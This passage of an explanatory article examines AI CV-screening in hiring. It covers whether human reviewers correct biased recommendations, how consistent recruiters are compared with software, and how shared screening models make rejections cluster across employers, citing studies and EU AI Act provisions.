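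Applicants may also struggle to obtain the evidence. In May 2026, another judge in the case ruled that Workday could withhold its bias-testing data because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results in their legal work, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. If a vendor's lawyers commissioned a rewording test in the same way, the results might also stay confidential.

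### Do human reviewers correct the software?

Many employers have a person check the software's decisions. In one survey, about 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). How much this protects applicants depends on whether reviewers reach their own conclusions.

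In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this with 528 people in the United States, recruited online. Each participant had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs, then chose three candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white and two from one other racial group. The fifth was clearly unsuitable. Anyone who avoided the unsuitable candidate therefore had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

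In the first round, participants saw no AI advice. In the other three, they saw simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased towards one group, or completely biased. The table shows how often participants chose two white candidates for highly paid jobs, such as construction manager or nurse practitioner.

| Recommendations | Chose two white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
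| Moderately in favour of white candidates | 75% |
| Only white candidates | 90% |
| Moderately in favour of non-white candidates | 25% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% |

Reversing the most extreme advice changed the result from 90% to 9%. When the bias was moderate, participants' choices closely matched the simulated AI's rate of preference. In some conditions, the recommendations influenced even people who rated them as poor. Hiring experience made no significant difference in a further analysis, though most participants had little of it.

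The experiment varied the candidates' race, not the wording of their CVs, but it implies that a rewording that changes the recommendation may well change the reviewer's decision too. An employer might then believe that a person had independently confirmed the result.

Participants lost little by following the advice, because the four main candidates were equally good and the recommendation was a reasonable way to break the tie. The unsuitable candidate was never recommended, so the study can't show whether people would accept obviously wrong advice. Reviewers may be better at correcting large mistakes than these results suggest. But rewording changes decisions most often for borderline applicants, where a reviewer has the least reason to overrule the software.

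Recruiters may overestimate their independence from AI tools. The 22 recruiting professionals in *Resume-ing Control* (2026) believed they had the final say, although AI tools were already shaping which information and candidates they saw. Human review can't protect applicants whose CVs never reach a recruiter.

Some evidence also favours human judgement. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that, on a real recruitment platform, candidate lists chosen by human recruiters were fairer by gender than those chosen by AI alone. The lists were fairer still when recruiters deliberated more. This fits the argument in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, that human oversight means little unless reviewers have enough time, information and authority to disagree.

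Article 14 of the AI Act, which the EU has postponed along with Article 15, addresses part of this problem by requiring developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can recognise the tendency to over-rely on the output and can override that output. A simple precaution would be to hide the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a decision. Wilson and colleagues did not test this, but their participants chose applicants from the two groups at about equal rates when they had no advice. The same precaution would help when an employer refers a CV to a person because the screen's decision changes with the wording.

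Job seekers value human involvement highly. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between hypothetical hiring processes. They were about 29 percentage points more likely to choose a process if a person made the decision after seeing AI suggestions than if AI decided alone. The effects of an appeal, an opt-out and a bias audit were smaller. But a process that applicants prefer won't necessarily correct more mistakes.

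### Are people more consistent?

An unstable screen may still be an improvement if the recruiters it replaces are less stable. To compare them fairly, an employer could give recruiters the same CV twice, some weeks apart, and then a reworded version, mixed in with enough other CVs that the recruiters don't recognise it. Running the same test on the software would show whether the software or the recruiters changed more decisions, and how many of those changes came from the wording. Comparing different recruiters' decisions on one CV would show how much an applicant's chances depend on who reads it.

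The available evidence is less direct. *Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High Stakes Decisions* compared how people and AI systems choose job candidates, and found that a model with a large random component best described the human choices. Some of that apparent randomness could reflect reasons the model didn't include, such as a recruiter's knowledge of a particular employer.

Hurried readers evidently make serious mistakes even without software. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, participants chose the clearly unsuitable candidate in 345 of 2,300 rounds, or 15%. The researchers treated this as a sign of inattention and excluded those rounds. The participants were not professional recruiters, but they had about a minute for each suitable CV, which the researchers chose to match the time pressure of real screening.

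Employers also disagree with each other. Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Kline and colleagues (2022), who sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The companies contacted about 24% of the applicants. If each application had an independent 24% chance of being contacted, two companies would respond differently to the same applicant about 36% of the time (2 × 0.24 × 0.76). This is close to the 32% calculated earlier for two submissions of one CV to a commercial platform, but the figures measure different things. Two companies may have different vacancies and numbers of applicants, while the platform scored the same CV for identical listings.

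A larger study sometimes cited in support of AI recruitment tested interviews, not CV screening. Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes the experiment, in which Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then assessed every applicant and made the hiring decisions.

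Applicants whom the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to receive an offer and 17% more likely to be in the job after 30 days. They also gave more relevant information and used fewer filler words. Jabarian attributes the results to the AI drawing out more useful evidence about the applicants. This suggests that standardised questioning can help people make better decisions. But the AI made none of the decisions, so the result is not evidence that a language model would judge two wordings of one CV alike.

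### When many employers use the same screen

If many employers use the same model, a phrase that the model penalizes can hurt an applicant's chances at all of them, whereas a recruiter's odd dislike of a phrase affects applicants to only one employer.

Suppose a screen rejects 20% of qualified applicants because of how they phrased their experience, and each applicant sends the same CV to five employers. If all five employers use the same screen with similar instructions, and the phrasing always affects its decisions in the same way, 20% of the applicants will be rejected everywhere. If the employers use five screens whose mistakes are unrelated, only about 0.03% will be (0.2^5). If a shared screen's decisions vary randomly between runs, fewer applicants are rejected everywhere than if its mistakes are consistent, because each submission gives the applicant a new chance.

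The pymetrics data, which cover 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, show how often the same applicants were rejected repeatedly. The software reused an applicant's game results for later applications within 330 days. It used 555 models for 1,746 positions, so many positions shared a model. Different models also tended to reject the same people. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any. If each application had an independent 41.8% chance of rejection, the average in the data, the figure would be about 3%. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten.

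Bommasani and colleagues then ran a sample of applicants through 495 of the models. Every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52. But when they simulated applications to positions similar to those each person had chosen, applicants had to apply to 25 to bring the risk of rejection by all of them below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, ten applications would have been enough.

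The games involve no CVs, and the software always gives the same score for the same results, so this study doesn't measure the effect of wording. It also can't show how much of the repeated rejection was a mistake, because someone who lacks a skill that many jobs require should do badly with many employers, however those employers screen applicants.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used the experiment by Kline and colleagues, in which the number of applicants whom every company ignored was close to what independent decisions would produce. They see the contrast as evidence that shared software makes rejections cluster. But Kline and colleagues designed the CVs to be equally appealing to each employer, so there was little reason for the same applicants to be rejected repeatedly, even if the employers judged them in similar ways. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how much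 of the clustering comes from using one vendor.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) raises the more basic objection that if the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the same number of people will end up without a job whether or not employers share a screen. But a shared screen can still change who those people are. If it reacts to wording, it may repeatedly reject qualified applicants who could have got a job by describing the same experience differently.
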